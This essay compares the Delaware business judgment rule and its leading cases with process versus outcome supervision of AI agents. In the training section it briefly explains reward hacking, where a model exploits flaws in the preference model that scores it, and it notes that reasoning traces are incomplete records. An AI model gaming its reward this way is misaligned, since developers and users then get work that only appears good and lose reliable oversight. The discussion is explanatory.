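# Judging AI Agents by Their Decision Process: The Business Judgment Rule and Process Supervision

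## Judging a decision by how it was made or by how it turned out

We can judge a decision by how it was made or by how it turned out. American courts mostly judge company directors' decisions by how they were made. Under the business judgment rule, courts presume that directors decided on an informed basis, in good faith and in the company's interest, and they decline to ask whether the decision was a good one. People who build and use AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through many steps with little human supervision, now face the same choice. They can reward, trust or blame an agent for how it works or for the results it gets.

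### One purchase, told four ways

Suppose the board of a food company has to decide whether to buy one of its suppliers for $40 million. Most of the supplier's income comes from one customer, whose contract is about to run out. The supplier will be worth $60 million if the customer renews and $10 million if it doesn't. Based on the facts available when the board decides, the chance of renewal is 80%.

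Suppose a careful board is deciding whether to buy a business. The directors read the accounts, pay an outside firm for a valuation, ask what happens if the business loses its big customer, and write down the answers. Then they vote to buy. Their company ends up $20 million ahead if the customer renews and loses $30 million if the customer goes bankrupt. Now suppose a careless board discusses the same purchase for ten minutes at the end of a long meeting, opens none of the papers, and votes to buy because the chief executive likes the idea. The possible outcomes and their odds are the same.

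Process review means judging a decision by how it was made, given what was known at the time. A reviewer using it clears the careful board and faults the careless one, whether or not the customer renews. Outcome review means judging a decision by what happened afterwards, so the reviewer clears whichever board got the renewal. Amstat News' *Winning Isn't the Only Thing* (2026), a column by the statistician Mark Otto, names the four combinations of good or bad process and good or bad outcome, using terms partly borrowed from poker.

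| The board | The customer | Process review | Outcome review | Otto's name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Renews | Clears | Clears | Deserved win |
| Careful | Goes bankrupt | Clears | Faults | Bad beat |
| Careless | Renews | Faults | Clears | Dumb luck |
| Careless | Goes bankrupt | Faults | Faults | Just deserts |

The two kinds of review disagree when a good process turns out badly (a bad beat) or a bad process turns out well (dumb luck). Otto thinks dumb luck does the most damage, because the rewards arrive before anyone notices the flawed process. The careless board has just made $20 million, so it has little reason to handle its next purchase differently.

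Poker players criticize judging a hand by who won the pot as "resulting". A play that wins 51% of the time is the right play, even though it loses 49% of the time. The National Academies' *Advancing the Art and Science of Decision-Making* (2026), a guide that draws on the experience of transport officials, applies the same lesson to hiring: a company may call a hire good because the new employee performs well, without asking whether it chose that person thoughtfully or fairly. The guide also cites management writers who call outcomes "irrelevant as a measure of decision quality".

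That is easy to accept in the supplier story, which gives the odds. Real decisions seldom come with known odds, so it can be hard to tell which row of the table they belong in. Otto gives the example of American wildlife officials who used a model to help set duck hunting rules. In a dry year, with few ducks about, the model unexpectedly recommended another generous season. It had a learning component, and a heavy harvest in a poor year would have provided a lot of information for it to learn from. The technical team accepted the recommendation, mainly to keep regulators and hunters committed to the system. None of the regional regulators used the full season available to them. Otto still can't say whether the team decided well or was lucky, and he asks whether the team should have understood the model's prediction better before deferring to it.

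### Process, merits and result

In all four versions of the supplier story, the company made the same purchase at the same price. On the day of the vote, the supplier's expected worth, with each possible value weighted by its chance, was 0.8 × $60 million + 0.2 × $10 million, or $50 million. The company paid $40 million, so the purchase was equally good whether or not the directors had opened the papers.

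A reviewer can also judge whether the decision itself was a good one when it was made, which is called merits review. This ignores what the customer later did, which outcome review considers, and how hard the board worked, which process review considers. In the supplier story, the reviewer reaches the same verdict in all four cases.

At a different price, a careful process can lead to a bad decision. Suppose the careful board reads everything, takes all the advice, and still wrongly concludes that the chance of renewal is 95%. On that figure the supplier is worth $57.5 million, so the board pays $55 million. The board skipped no step, but the company has paid $5 million more than the evidence supported. There is still an 80% chance that the customer will renew and the company will come out $5 million ahead, in which case anyone reviewing the outcome will find nothing wrong.

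Writers on decision-making often mix process with merits. Amstat News labels the rows of its grid good and bad process, but Otto also writes that a decision should be judged by what it was likely to lead to. That is a merits standard, and under it the careless board decided well. The National Academies put process ahead of outcome, but their criteria for a good decision begin with whether the decision-maker's beliefs fit the facts and whether the choice fits the organization's values. A reviewer probably couldn't check either without forming some view of the merits.

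Courts have had more practice at separating the two. In England and Wales, people can challenge a public body's decision through judicial review, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Judicial review* describes as a challenge to the way the body decided, "rather than the rights and wrongs of the conclusion reached". The judge will not replace the body's view of the correct answer with their own. A public body that loses may be free to make the same decision again if it does so lawfully. Under this approach, our careless directors would have to read the papers, but they could then vote the same way.

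A reviewer who looks only at how a decision was made is showing deference, a policy of accepting a decision once certain conditions are met, even if the reviewer might have decided differently. Process review does not require deference. An employer could check that a manager followed every step and still overrule the manager because the choice was poor.

### Directors, shareholders and Delaware

Shareholders own a company, and directors sit on the board that runs it or oversees those who do. *The Delaware Way*, an official guide to the State of Delaware's company law, sets out the directors' duties. The duty of care requires them to be informed and attentive when they make decisions, and the duty of loyalty requires them to put the company's interest before any other, including their own. Shareholders who believe that directors broke one of these duties can sue to hold them liable for the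 loss, which the directors may have to pay out of their own pockets. According to the guide, the business judgment rule protects a decision even if it later turns out to have been unwise.

Delaware matters because an American company can incorporate in any state, wherever it does business, and that state's law then governs the relations between its directors and shareholders. The Delaware Division of Corporations' *2025 Annual Report* says that about 2.28 million businesses have chosen Delaware, including more than two-thirds of the Fortune 500. The state's specialist business court, the Court of Chancery, has written most of the modern American case law on corporations. Its appeals go straight to the Delaware Supreme Court.

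Delaware's hold on incorporations has loosened a little. Benjamin Edwards and Carliss Chatman, in an abstract reproduced in Legal Theory Blog's *Edwards & Chatman on DExit for Dollars* (2026), put the state's share of companies going public at 61.8% in 2025, against a historical average near 87%. The state's own figure is nearly 70%. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz has left Delaware and urged others to follow, and Texas has set up its own business court. Delaware's existing case law is still just as useful as a record of how judges review other people's decisions.

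Two more legal terms, agent and principal, need care because people who write about AI use them loosely. In law, an agent is someone who agrees to act on behalf of another person, the principal, and under that person's control. Economists use the terms for almost any case in which one party relies on another to act, including shareholders and directors. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) points out that under the standard summary of American agency law, directors are not true agents of the shareholders. Under the same summary, software is not an agent either. For now, a computer program is an instrument of whoever uses it. Some scholars disagree.

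AI developers have nonetheless borrowed the vocabulary. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), in which Anthropic describes how its Claude models should behave, uses "principals" for those whose instructions the model should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act, chiefly the businesses that build on the model and the people who use it. The looser, economic sense is useful here because it brings out a difficulty that boards and AI agents share. As Kolt observes, the agent is likely to have information that the principal lacks.

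### How a model learns, and what an agent leaves behind

A language model contains a vast number of adjustable values called weights. Developers first train it on enormous amounts of text and other data, which gives it a broad base of information. Then they refine it, often by reinforcement learning. The model produces an answer, the answer receives a reward or a penalty, and the training procedure adjusts the weights to make answers like the rewarded ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two common forms of reinforcement learning, one that rewards outputs people prefer and one suited to tasks with a right answer, such as mathematics or programming.

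*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, explains where the scores come from. An ordinary program can check the answer to a mathematics problem against the correct one, and it returns the same score every time using very little compute. Nobody can write such a program for general helpfulness, so developers train a second model on human preferences and use it to assign scores. The second model only approximates what people want, and the model in training can learn to exploit the second model's errors. This is one form of reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

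Many current models write at length before they answer. The text a model writes while working towards an answer or action is called its reasoning trace, or chain of thought. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a riddle about something that is dark in the morning light, lives up high until it is ground, and sits dry until it is drowned. A model that answered at once said "sugar cube", while one that reasoned first considered a pencil, coffee beans and a candle before settling on the coffee bean.

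A trace looks a lot like the minutes of a board meeting, but Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) warn in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that traces are incomplete records of how a model reached its answer. They also explain that developers of reasoning models typically reward the final answer and do not grade the trace.

An AI agent is a model that developers have connected to tools, such as a web browser, a memory store or a payment system, and to software that lets it plan, take a step, look at the result and plan again. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) gives an example from finance, where a language model can describe an investment strategy while an agent can carry out the trades. Kolt imagines a user who gives an agent $100,000 and tells it to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months. The user doesn't specify which platforms the agent may use or when it must check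 back. This leaves nearly everything to the agent's discretion, much as shareholders leave the running of a company to its board.

### Where the choice arises for AI

Suppose the food company now has an AI agent search for suppliers. At three separate points, someone will have to choose whether to judge by process or by outcome.

Developers first judge an AI agent during training, through the feedback it learns from. They can score its final results (outcome supervision) or its steps or proposals (process supervision). *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, an essay from the AI research organization Ought, applies the contrast to an AI adviser on business decisions. Developers could train the adviser on the returns its choices earned, so that it learns to pick actions that look good in hindsight. Or they could train it to imitate actions that a human supervisor, given time and good tools, approves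 before the results are known. Ought treats these as the ends of a spectrum and expects most real systems to fall somewhere between them. A judgment at this stage changes what the model will do next time and has nothing to do with blame.

The choice between judging the process and judging the outcome comes up again after the agent has acted, when the company must decide whether to keep using it, restrict it or switch it off. Reviewing the process then depends on which records were saved. According to *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), a model's activity log includes the prompts, outside material such as web pages, the reasoning traces, and the actions the model planned and took. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends describing an incident as a trajectory, meaning the whole path that led to the harmful state. It also recommends saving as much as possible of the information available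 to the agent along the way, because some of it may disappear after the run.

Both works are about incidents, so the review they describe begins only after something has gone wrong. If an agent bought the supplier without opening the accounts and made $20 million, there would be no investigation, and probably no one would read its log. A company that examines only its losses is still using outcomes to choose which processes to review. Amstat News recommends auditing good outcomes the same way as bad ones.

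Kolt doubts that financial penalties or social disapproval could work on an AI system as they do on a person, and wants the law to divide responsibility among the people who design, operate and use it. A court deciding those people's liability would have two processes to consider. One is how the agent decided on the purchase, and the other is how the developer tested the agent and how the directors came to trust it with $40 million.

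The answer need not be the same at all three points. A developer might train a model purely on results, while the company that uses it reviews its conduct purely on process, and a court might make either company pay for a loss however careful it had been. At each point, the awkward cases are the two in the middle of the table: the careful purchase that lost $30 million and the careless one that made $20 million. They raise the question of when, if ever, a record of careful decision-making should excuse a bad result, and when a careless decision should be condemned despite a good one.

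## What a court checks under the business judgment rule

Delaware courts almost always excuse a bad result when the record shows that the directors made the decision carefully. Directors can lose their legal protection if the record shows carelessness, but they seldom pay damages.

When a shareholder sues over a board's decision, the court presumes that the directors were informed, honest and loyal, and the shareholder has to prove otherwise. Courts still quote the wording of this presumption from *Aronson v. Lewis*, a 1984 ruling of the Delaware Supreme Court. A court asks five questions to decide whether the shareholder has overcome the presumption.

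| What the court asks | What the shareholder must show | What follows if the shareholder succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Did the board make a decision? | The directors never considered the matter | The rule does not apply, and the court asks whether they neglected their duties |
| Were the directors free of conflict? | Those who decided stood to gain personally, or depended on someone who did | The directors must prove that the deal was entirely fair |
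| Were they informed? | They were grossly negligent in informing themselves | The directors must prove entire fairness, but the company's charter usually rules out damages |
| Did they act in good faith? | They meant harm, or knowingly neglected their job | The directors must prove entire fairness, and the charter can't protect them |
| Could any rational purpose explain the decision? | No sensible businessperson could think the company got enough in return | The court can treat the decision as waste and hold the directors liable |

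Judges don't always follow this order, and they often combine the last two questions. A shareholder who fails on all five loses the case, no matter how much money the company lost.

### A decision by people with nothing to gain

The rule protects decisions, including a decision to do nothing, as long as the directors considered the matter. In *Kaplan v. Centex* (1971), the Court of Chancery found that directors and officers had mentioned the disputed transactions to one another, but it did not find that the directors had ever judged them, so it had no business judgment to defer to. When a board fails to notice trouble, courts use a separate test for failures of supervision.

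A director has a conflict if the deal brings him a benefit that the shareholders don't share, or if he is too close to someone who gets one. One conflicted director on a large board may not matter. If most of the board has a conflict, or if a controlling shareholder is on the other side of the deal, the presumption usually no longer applies.

The directors then have to prove entire fairness, which covers both how they handled the deal and what the company paid or received. The standard example is *Weinberger v. UOP* (1983). Signal, which owned just over half of UOP, bought out the other shareholders at $21 a share. Two UOP directors who also worked for Signal had used UOP's information to write a study for Signal. The study concluded that any price up to $24 would be a good investment, but the two directors never showed it to UOP's outside directors. The Delaware Supreme Court found that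 Signal had not dealt fairly and sent the case back to the lower court to reconsider the price.

Suppose the directors of our food company had owned the supplier they were buying. A judge would have to work out what the supplier was worth on the day of the vote. It was worth $50 million, so a price of $40 million would look fair and a price of $55 million would not. Courts therefore do review the merits of business decisions when they have a reason to distrust the people who made them.

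*Delaware’s Business Judgment Rule*, a guide by the Delaware law firm Ross Aronstam & Moritz, describes other heightened standards of review that courts have developed for boards that fall in between. These apply, for example, when a board fights off a takeover or sells control of the company, because its directors may be thinking about their own jobs.

### Two hours at Trans Union

If the directors had no conflict, the shareholder can still try to show that they were uninformed. Directors must consider all the important information reasonably available to them before they decide. They fail this duty only if they were grossly negligent, which an earlier Delaware case described as acting recklessly and outside the bounds of reason.

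*Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985) is the one case in which Delaware courts held directors without a conflict of interest liable for damages for breaching the duty of care, according to Open Casebook's *The Duty of Care*, a set of teaching materials that reprints the opinion.

Trans Union leased railcars and had more tax credits than it could use. Its chief executive, Jerome Van Gorkom, was approaching 65 and mandatory retirement. In September 1980 he began to think about selling the company and settled on a price of $55 a share, or $690 million in all. He relied on the finance department's rough calculation of whether a buyer could borrow most of the price and repay it out of Trans Union's own cash, not on an estimate of what the company was worth. This looked very easy at $50 a share and very difficult at $60.

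On Saturday, September 13, Van Gorkom took his figure to the home of Jay Pritzker, a takeover specialist he knew socially. Within days Pritzker was ready to offer $55 a share and wanted an answer by Sunday the 21st. Van Gorkom called a board meeting for noon on Saturday the 20th and told almost nobody what it was about. Senior managers learned of the offer an hour before the board did, and nearly all of them opposed the sale. The chief financial officer, Donald Romans, thought the price was too low.

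The directors listened to Van Gorkom for 20 minutes with no documents in front of them. Romans told them that $55 was at the low end of the range of fair prices, and nobody asked him why. After about two hours, they approved the sale. Van Gorkom signed the agreement that evening at a party he was hosting, though neither he nor any other director had read it.

The shareholders may not have done badly. The sale price was 48% above the last closing price and 39% above the highest price of the previous six years. Trans Union's bankers then spent three months looking for a better bid, working from a list of more than 150 companies, and never got a firm one. The buyout firm KKR offered $60 a share and withdrew three hours later. Holders of 69.9% of the shares voted for the sale, and holders of 7.25% voted against.

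The trial judge ruled for the directors, and the Delaware Supreme Court reversed by three votes to two. The majority judged the vote of September 20 only on what the directors could reasonably have known that day, so the later failure to find a better bid could not show that they had been informed. The high premium over the market price didn't help them either, because the directors themselves believed that the market undervalued the stock, and they had nothing else to compare the $55 with.

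The board could have met the majority's standard at little expense. An internal valuation from Romans could have replaced an outside one, and the board still had 36 hours before Pritzker's deadline. Directors don't have to read every contract they approve, but the majority wanted "some credible contemporary evidence" that they knew what they were doing.

Justice McNeilly, dissenting, accepted the majority's account of the law but thought it had the facts wrong. The five inside directors had worked at Trans Union for a combined 116 years, and one outside director had taken part in 31 or 32 takeovers. The board had reviewed a five-year forecast in July and a long consultants' study of the company in August. He wrote that these men "knew Trans Union like the back of their hands". The majority replied that nobody had mentioned the forecast or the study at the meeting, and that neither was a valuation.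 McNeilly treated the directors' existing knowledge as evidence that they were informed, while the majority looked for evidence that they had applied it to this price.

The court held that the directors had breached their duty because of their process, without deciding that $55 was too low. It sent the case back for a judge to value the shares as of September 20, and the directors would owe damages only if the shares had been worth more than $55. The case settled for $23.5 million. Critics have complained ever since that the ruling rewards directors for following formalities, and according to Open Casebook, it is doubtful that a Delaware court would impose liability on the same facts today.

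### Stupid, egregious and protected

Under *Van Gorkom*, directors lose the protection of the business judgment rule if they were grossly negligent. A shareholder might misread this and argue that a decision was so bad that the directors must have been grossly negligent to make it.

In *In re Caremark International Inc. Derivative Litigation*, Allen (1996), who then headed the Court of Chancery as chancellor, rejected the argument that a bad enough decision makes directors liable. Caremark, a health care company, had paid about $250 million to settle claims over improper payments to doctors, and shareholders accused its directors of failing to supervise the business. Before turning to supervision, Allen wrote that directors are not liable for a decision they made, even if a judge or jury thinks it "stupid", "egregious" or "irrational", as long as their process was either rational or "employed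 in a good faith effort to advance corporate interests".

Read literally, the "or" in that test protects directors who honestly tried to inform themselves, even if they did so in a muddled way. Allen also thought the word "negligence" was misleading here. In an ordinary negligence case, such as a car crash, the court asks what a reasonable person would have done. He did not want courts to ask that about a board's choices, partly because directors who feared how a court would answer would avoid risks that investors want them to take.

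An older New York case shows how much this can protect directors. American Express had bought shares in another firm, and their value had collapsed. It could have sold them and used the loss to cut its tax bill, but the board distributed the shares to American Express's own shareholders, which kept the loss out of the company's reported earnings. Open Casebook puts the lost tax benefit at $80 million in today's money, with no convincing benefit in return. The directors had considered this objection before going ahead, and the court left their decision alone.

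The Delaware Supreme Court took the same view in *Brehm v. Eisner* (2000), an early decision in the Disney litigation. It held that courts do not weigh directors' judgments or even decide whether they are reasonable, because due care in making decisions is "process due care only". Under that standard, a judge could not overrule the food company's careful board even in the version where it misjudged the odds and paid $55 million for a supplier worth $50 million, and even if the judge could see the mistake.

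### Disney's $130 million severance

The full Disney case tested how good a process has to be. In 1995 Michael Eisner, who ran Disney, wanted to hire his friend Michael Ovitz as president. Ovitz was a founder of Creative Artists Agency, Hollywood's leading talent agency, and made $20 million to $25 million a year there. He would not leave without protection in case the new job went wrong. His five-year contract therefore promised him a large payment if Disney dismissed him without cause, with more money the earlier that happened. He fitted in badly with the other executives, and Disney dismissed him after 14 months. He left with about $130 million, including $38.5 million in cash and the rest in stock options.

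Shareholders sued in January 1997. Their second complaint described a process at least as bad as Trans Union's. It alleged that the board's compensation committee had met for just under an hour, with other business on the agenda, and seemed to have spent more time on a $250,000 fee for the director who negotiated the contract than on the contract itself. The members saw a rough summary of the terms but no spreadsheet of possible payouts, and they heard from no expert. Chandler (2003), who had succeeded Allen as chancellor, had to assume that these allegations were true at this stage of *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation*. He refused to dismiss the case because, on those facts, the directors "failed to exercise any business judgment."

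The evidence at the 37-day trial looked rather different. Two directors on the committee, Irwin Russell and Raymond Watson, had worked through the value of the options with a pay consultant in August. Watson had made spreadsheets of what Ovitz might earn and testified that he shared them with the committee. The members could also tell from a term sheet that an early dismissal would cost about $40 million in cash, plus the options. They knew roughly what the options might be worth because Disney had given similar ones to Eisner and to Ovitz's predecessor. In 2005 Chandler ruled for the directors on every claim.

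The Delaware Supreme Court upheld the trial judge's ruling in *In re The Walt Disney Company Derivative Litigation* (2006). The court said that under best practice, every committee member would have received a spreadsheet, prepared with an expert's help, showing what Ovitz would receive in each foreseeable situation, including dismissal in each year of the contract. Someone who understood the figures would have explained them, and the spreadsheet would have gone into the minutes. Disney's committee did much less, and two of its four members could not remember at trial whether they had seen Watson's figures. The court still held that the committee knew the important facts, and that falling short of best practice is not gross negligence.

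The court observed that if Disney's committee had followed best practice, there would have been no need to litigate what its members knew. The directors weren't held liable, but the thin record kept them in court for more than nine years.

I is hard to say how different the two boards really were.

Disney's committee and Trans Union's board both met briefly, without the contract in front of them. But colleagues of Disney's committee had done the calculations beforehand, and the committee was hiring one executive, while Trans Union's board was selling the whole company. Open Casebook suggests that Delaware's courts kept the doctrine of *Van Gorkom* but applied it more leniently.

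The shareholders also argued that Disney's directors had acted in bad faith. A director who sets out to harm the company clearly acts in bad faith. Chandler's definition also covered "intentional dereliction of duty, a conscious disregard for one's responsibilities", and the Supreme Court approved it. Gross negligence alone is not enough. A director who fails to ask about the price acts in bad faith if he knows he should ask and chooses not to, but not if he simply forgets. Ross Aronstam & Moritz note that Delaware's courts now treat good faith as part of the duty of loyalty, not as an independent duty on the same footing as loyalty and care.

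### Waste, and how much merits review survives

A shareholder who can't fault the directors' motives or preparation can argue only that the decision was irrational. In *Brehm*, the court called irrationality the outer limit of the business judgment rule. A decision beyond that limit is usually called waste, meaning an exchange so one-sided that no businessperson of ordinary, sound judgment could think the company had received enough in return.

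Disney's shareholders made this claim too, arguing that the contract gave Ovitz a reason to get himself dismissed as soon as possible. The Delaware Supreme Court answered that the payment had a rational purpose when Disney agreed to it, which was to persuade Ovitz to leave a business where he expected to earn $150 million to $200 million in commissions. The purpose didn't have to be a good one, and it didn't matter that the hire had failed.

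In *Caremark*, Allen listed "irrational" among the faults that bring no liability, but *Brehm* put irrational decisions outside the rule. Allen's 1989 opinion on the sale of RJR Nabisco suggests a way to reconcile the two. He wrote that when courts ask whether a decision was egregious or beyond reason, they are really looking for signs of bad faith. If nobody honestly trying to help the company could have made the decision, perhaps the directors weren't honestly trying to help it.

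That still requires a judge to look at the decision. David Rosenberg, a law professor, argues in *Galactic Stupidity and the Business Judgment Rule* (2007) that some merits review therefore survives, whatever courts say about process. A later case supports him. In 2009 Chandler dismissed most of a suit against Citigroup's directors over the bank's losses on subprime mortgages, but he let one claim of waste go forward, over a $68 million package for the departing chief executive, Charles Prince. Chandler asked whether Prince's promises in return, including one not to compete with the bank, could be worth that much. That question is about the merits, but the standard is so lenient that paying $55 million for a supplier worth $50 million would easily pass.

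### When carelessness costs nothing

*Van Gorkom* alarmed directors, and the price of their liability insurance rose sharply. In 1986 Delaware's legislature responded by adding section 102(b)(7) to its corporation law. The section lets a company include a clause in its charter (its founding document) that frees directors from paying damages for breaching the duty of care. The clause can't cover disloyalty, bad faith, knowing violations of the law, unlawful dividends or improper personal benefits. An existing company needs its shareholders' approval to add such a clause, and shareholders have approved them so readily that they are now standard. Since 2022 companies have been able to extend part of the protection to senior officers.

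Delaware law requires directors to be informed, but most companies have adopted these clauses, which protect directors from having to pay damages when they aren't. In the *Cornerstone* case (2015), the Delaware Supreme Court held that a shareholder seeking damages from an independent director must allege something the clause doesn't cover, even when the deal has to pass the entire fairness test. If our careless board had bought the supplier after a ten-minute discussion and lost $30 million, the directors would probably owe nothing. A court can still block a careless deal before it closes.

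### Other versions of the rule

Australia and Germany have written the rule into statutes, and both put more of the burden on directors than Delaware does. Section 180(2) of Australia's Corporations Act protects a director who makes a business judgment in good faith and for a proper purpose, has no material personal interest in it, and is informed to the extent he reasonably believes appropriate. He must also rationally believe that the decision is in the company's best interests. A belief fails that last condition only if no reasonable person in his position would hold it, so the threshold for reviewing the merits of a decision is about as high as in Delaware. Australia differs mainly in the burden of proof. In *ASIC v Rich* (2009), a New South Wales court held that the director has to prove that he meets the conditions.

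Section 93(1) of Germany's Stock Corporation Act has contained a similar rule since 2005. A member of the management board breaches no duty if, when making a business decision, he could reasonably assume that he was acting on adequate information and for the good of the company. If the company disputes that he took due care, he has to prove that he did. A poor record of his reasons therefore hurts a German director more than an American one, because in America the shareholder has to produce the evidence.

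Texas, by contrast, wrote the business judgment rule into statute in May 2025 for companies with publicly traded shares and for others that choose it. A shareholder must disprove part of the presumption and also prove a breach of duty that involved fraud, intentional misconduct, a knowing violation of the law or an act beyond the company's powers. Gross negligence alone is no longer enough, whatever the charter provides.

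Delaware changed its law two months earlier, on March 25, 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) describes the change as widely seen as an effort to win back companies that were thinking of leaving. The amendments deal with conflicts of interest. Under the earlier case law, a controlling shareholder who did business with the company could avoid entire fairness review only by getting approval from both an independent committee of directors and a majority of the other shareholders. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either approval is now enough, except in deals that take the company private.

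A shareholder of Clearway Energy soon challenged the new law. The company had completed an asset purchase with its majority shareholder in April 2024. According to the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Chancery Court of Delaware Granted Certification of Questions of Law* (2025), a committee that the board considered independent had approved the deal, but the other shareholders had never voted on it. The old law would have required the defendants to prove that the deal was fair. The shareholder argued that the legislature had unconstitutionally taken away the Court of Chancery's power to grant relief, and had done so retroactively.

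On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously upheld the amendments. According to Justia's *Delaware Supreme Court Opinion Summaries*, the court reasoned that the Court of Chancery can still hear such claims and that the legislature had changed only the standard for deciding them. The committee must still have known the important facts and acted in good faith and without gross negligence. If it did, a court cannot undo the deal or award damages, and it will not review whether the price was fair.

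## Why courts defer to directors

Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel, two scholars of company law, complained that the usual defenses of the business judgment rule don't explain why judges can't decide whether a manager was negligent in keeping on a subordinate who made bad loans. The same judges decide whether engineers designed a jet engine's compressors properly and whether a farmer's pomegranates met industry specifications. Courts and scholars have offered five main reasons for deferring to directors, but Telman (2007), in *The Business Judgment Rule, Disclosure, and Executive Compensation*, finds none of them convincing.

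### Judges are not business experts

In 1919 the Michigan Supreme Court refused to stop Henry Ford from expanding his factories, remarking that "judges are not business experts". Good business decisions take knowledge and experience that directors have and judges lack. Judges would therefore spoil more decisions than they improved, so they should leave business decisions to directors.

But judges know no more about surgery than about business, and they hear malpractice cases with the help of expert witnesses. Telman sees no reason experts couldn't help them assess a board's decision too. He also doubts that directors know much more about business than judges do. Outside directors, who have no job at the company, often bring common sense and integrity instead of special expertise, and many of Delaware's judges know business well. If a board relied on a hired expert, the judge can read the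 same report. Courts also determine what companies are worth when directors have a conflict of interest, though judges have no more expertise in those cases.

Rhee (2013), in *The Tort Foundation of Duty of Care and Business Judgment*, replies to the comparison with surgeons that a surgeon's mistake injures someone's body, while a director's usually costs only money. Courts are generally reluctant to award damages for purely financial losses caused by carelessness. Many such losses are someone else's gain. If Trans Union's shareholders sold too cheaply, for instance, Jay Pritzker got a bargain. This reply has limits, because a factory that nobody needs is a loss to society as a whole, and clients can sue careless lawyers and accountants, whose mistakes also usually cost only money.

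### Liability would make directors too cautious

Eugene Gagliardi founded TriFoods International, lost his job there in 1993 and kept 13% of the shares. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Gagliardi v. TriFoods International, Inc*, he blamed the company's decline on several poor board decisions, including buying a Connecticut factory with borrowed money. In *Gagliardi v. TriFoods* (1996), William Allen, who decided *Caremark* later that year, explained why shareholders shouldn't want directors to pay for decisions like these.

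Directors of large public companies usually own very few of the shares, so they receive little of the profit when a risky project succeeds. If courts held them liable when one failed, each could owe the entire loss, so they would turn down risky projects. Shareholders can spread their money across many companies, so they want each company to take risks that pay off on average. They are therefore better off if directors who act in good faith and give some minimal attention to procedure don't have to worry about liability.

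A director who can be held liable for failed projects may stand to lose far more than they gain. Suppose a project costs $100 million and returns $250 million with probability 0.6, and otherwise returns nothing. Its expected gain is 0.6 × $250 million − $100 million, or $50 million, and the share of a director who owns 0.1% of the company is $50,000. If a quarter of failures lead to a judgment against the director for the full $100 million, the director's expected liability is 0.4 × 0.25 × $100 million, or $10 million, which is 200 times the director's expected gain.

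Making judgments rarer doesn't help much, because the director breaks even only if one failure in 800 leads to a judgment. If ten directors split the judgment equally, the figure is one in 80. Allen wrote, in a passage Telman quotes, that "only a very small probability of director liability" could be enough to deter a board from risky projects. By contrast, an investor with equal stakes in 100 independent projects of this kind would lose money on about 40 and almost certainly come out well ahead overall.

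The weak point is the assumption that a quarter of failures lead to a judgment. Telman borrows an argument from another law professor, Franklin Gevurtz, that this director wouldn't be liable under an ordinary negligence test. The test compares the project's expected gain with its expected loss. Here the expected gain is $90 million (0.6 × $150 million) and the expected loss is $40 million (0.4 × $100 million). The project was a good bet, so a court that applied the test correctly would clear the director even after the project failed. Only directors who made bad bets would have to pay, and shareholders might be happy with that.

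The argument from caution therefore depends on courts making mistakes, though not many. A court would have to be remarkably accurate to condemn fewer than one in 800 good decisions that failed. Telman also objects that directors no longer need the rule to protect them. In addition to the charter clauses, companies can reimburse directors' costs, and insurers cover much of the rest. Ten former Enron directors paid $13 million of their own money, and former WorldCom directors paid $18 million, but those companies had collapsed amid criminal wrongdoing. If an insurer pays the $100 million, the director in the example has little to fear from a mistaken court.

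### Courts see decisions after they fail

One reason to expect courts to make mistakes comes from *Joy v. North* (1982), in which a Citytrust shareholder sued over a loan made by the company's chief executive. *Substance and Process in Corporate Law* (Bratton and Sepe, 2025) quotes the federal appeals court's reasoning at length. Directors often have to decide quickly, with incomplete information. A court looks at the decision years later, when it is hard to reconstruct what the directors faced and everyone knows what happened next. By then a sensible decision may look like "a wild hunch viewed years later against a background of perfect knowledge". On this reasoning, courts shouldn't judge such decisions because they can't do so fairly.

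Courts also see a skewed sample. If 100 boards approved the project in the example, about 40 would lose everything. Shareholders might sue some of those 40 boards but would have no reason to sue the other 60. A judge who knew only the cases that reached court would think the project always failed, although all 100 boards had made the same good bet.

However, courts review surgeons even though they hear about surgery only when it goes wrong. Telman points out that judges already know about the danger of hindsight and considers the business judgment rule an extreme way to deal with it. Experiments can test how far people can correct for hindsight.

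Hindsight can also distort process review. If the food company's customer has gone bankrupt, a judge may think the directors should obviously have asked one more question about the customer's finances. Process review has the advantage of using minutes and reports written before the result, but the judge deciding whether the directors did enough still knows how things turned out.

### The shareholders chose these directors

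In *Caremark*, Allen quoted a 1924 opinion in which Judge Learned Hand refused to hold a director liable for being poorly suited to his job, because "it is the same corporation that chose him that now seeks to charge him". Shareholders elect the directors and can vote them out. They also chose to buy their shares knowing that managers make mistakes. They should therefore accept directors' honest mistakes, and elect better directors if they want better judgment.

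In practice, shareholders seldom have much choice of directors. Telman cites Lucian Bebchuk's finding that, excluding hostile takeovers, challengers contested only about two board elections a year between 1996 and 2002 at companies worth more than $200 million. Shareholders have become more assertive since then. But even a real choice of directors wouldn't explain why courts defer to them, because patients choose their surgeons and can still sue them for negligence.

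Shareholders' votes for the charter clauses that followed *Van Gorkom* are better evidence of what they want. Velasco, in *Fiduciary Judgment Rules*, notes that nobody has since pushed hard to repeal the clauses, even as shareholders have grown more active, and concludes that shareholders prefer deference. The votes at least suggest that shareholders don't want to collect damages from careless directors. They are weaker evidence of whether shareholders want courts to review the merits of a deal before it closes, since the clauses don't prevent that.

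### Markets punish bad directors

The last argument is that courts aren't needed. A badly run company loses customers and its share price falls. Its managers then lose their jobs, or a buyer takes over the company and replaces them. If markets already give directors enough reason to do well, lawsuits only add costs.

Markets don't always work this way. Telman observes that even when they do, investors may have lost a great deal before they discover the problem and sell. A lower share price punishes the directors but doesn't compensate those investors.

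Investors also largely judge directors by results. If the project in the example fails, the share price will fall, however good the bet was, and the directors may lose their seats. Courts that defer to directors protect them from liability for a bad outcome, but not from these consequences.

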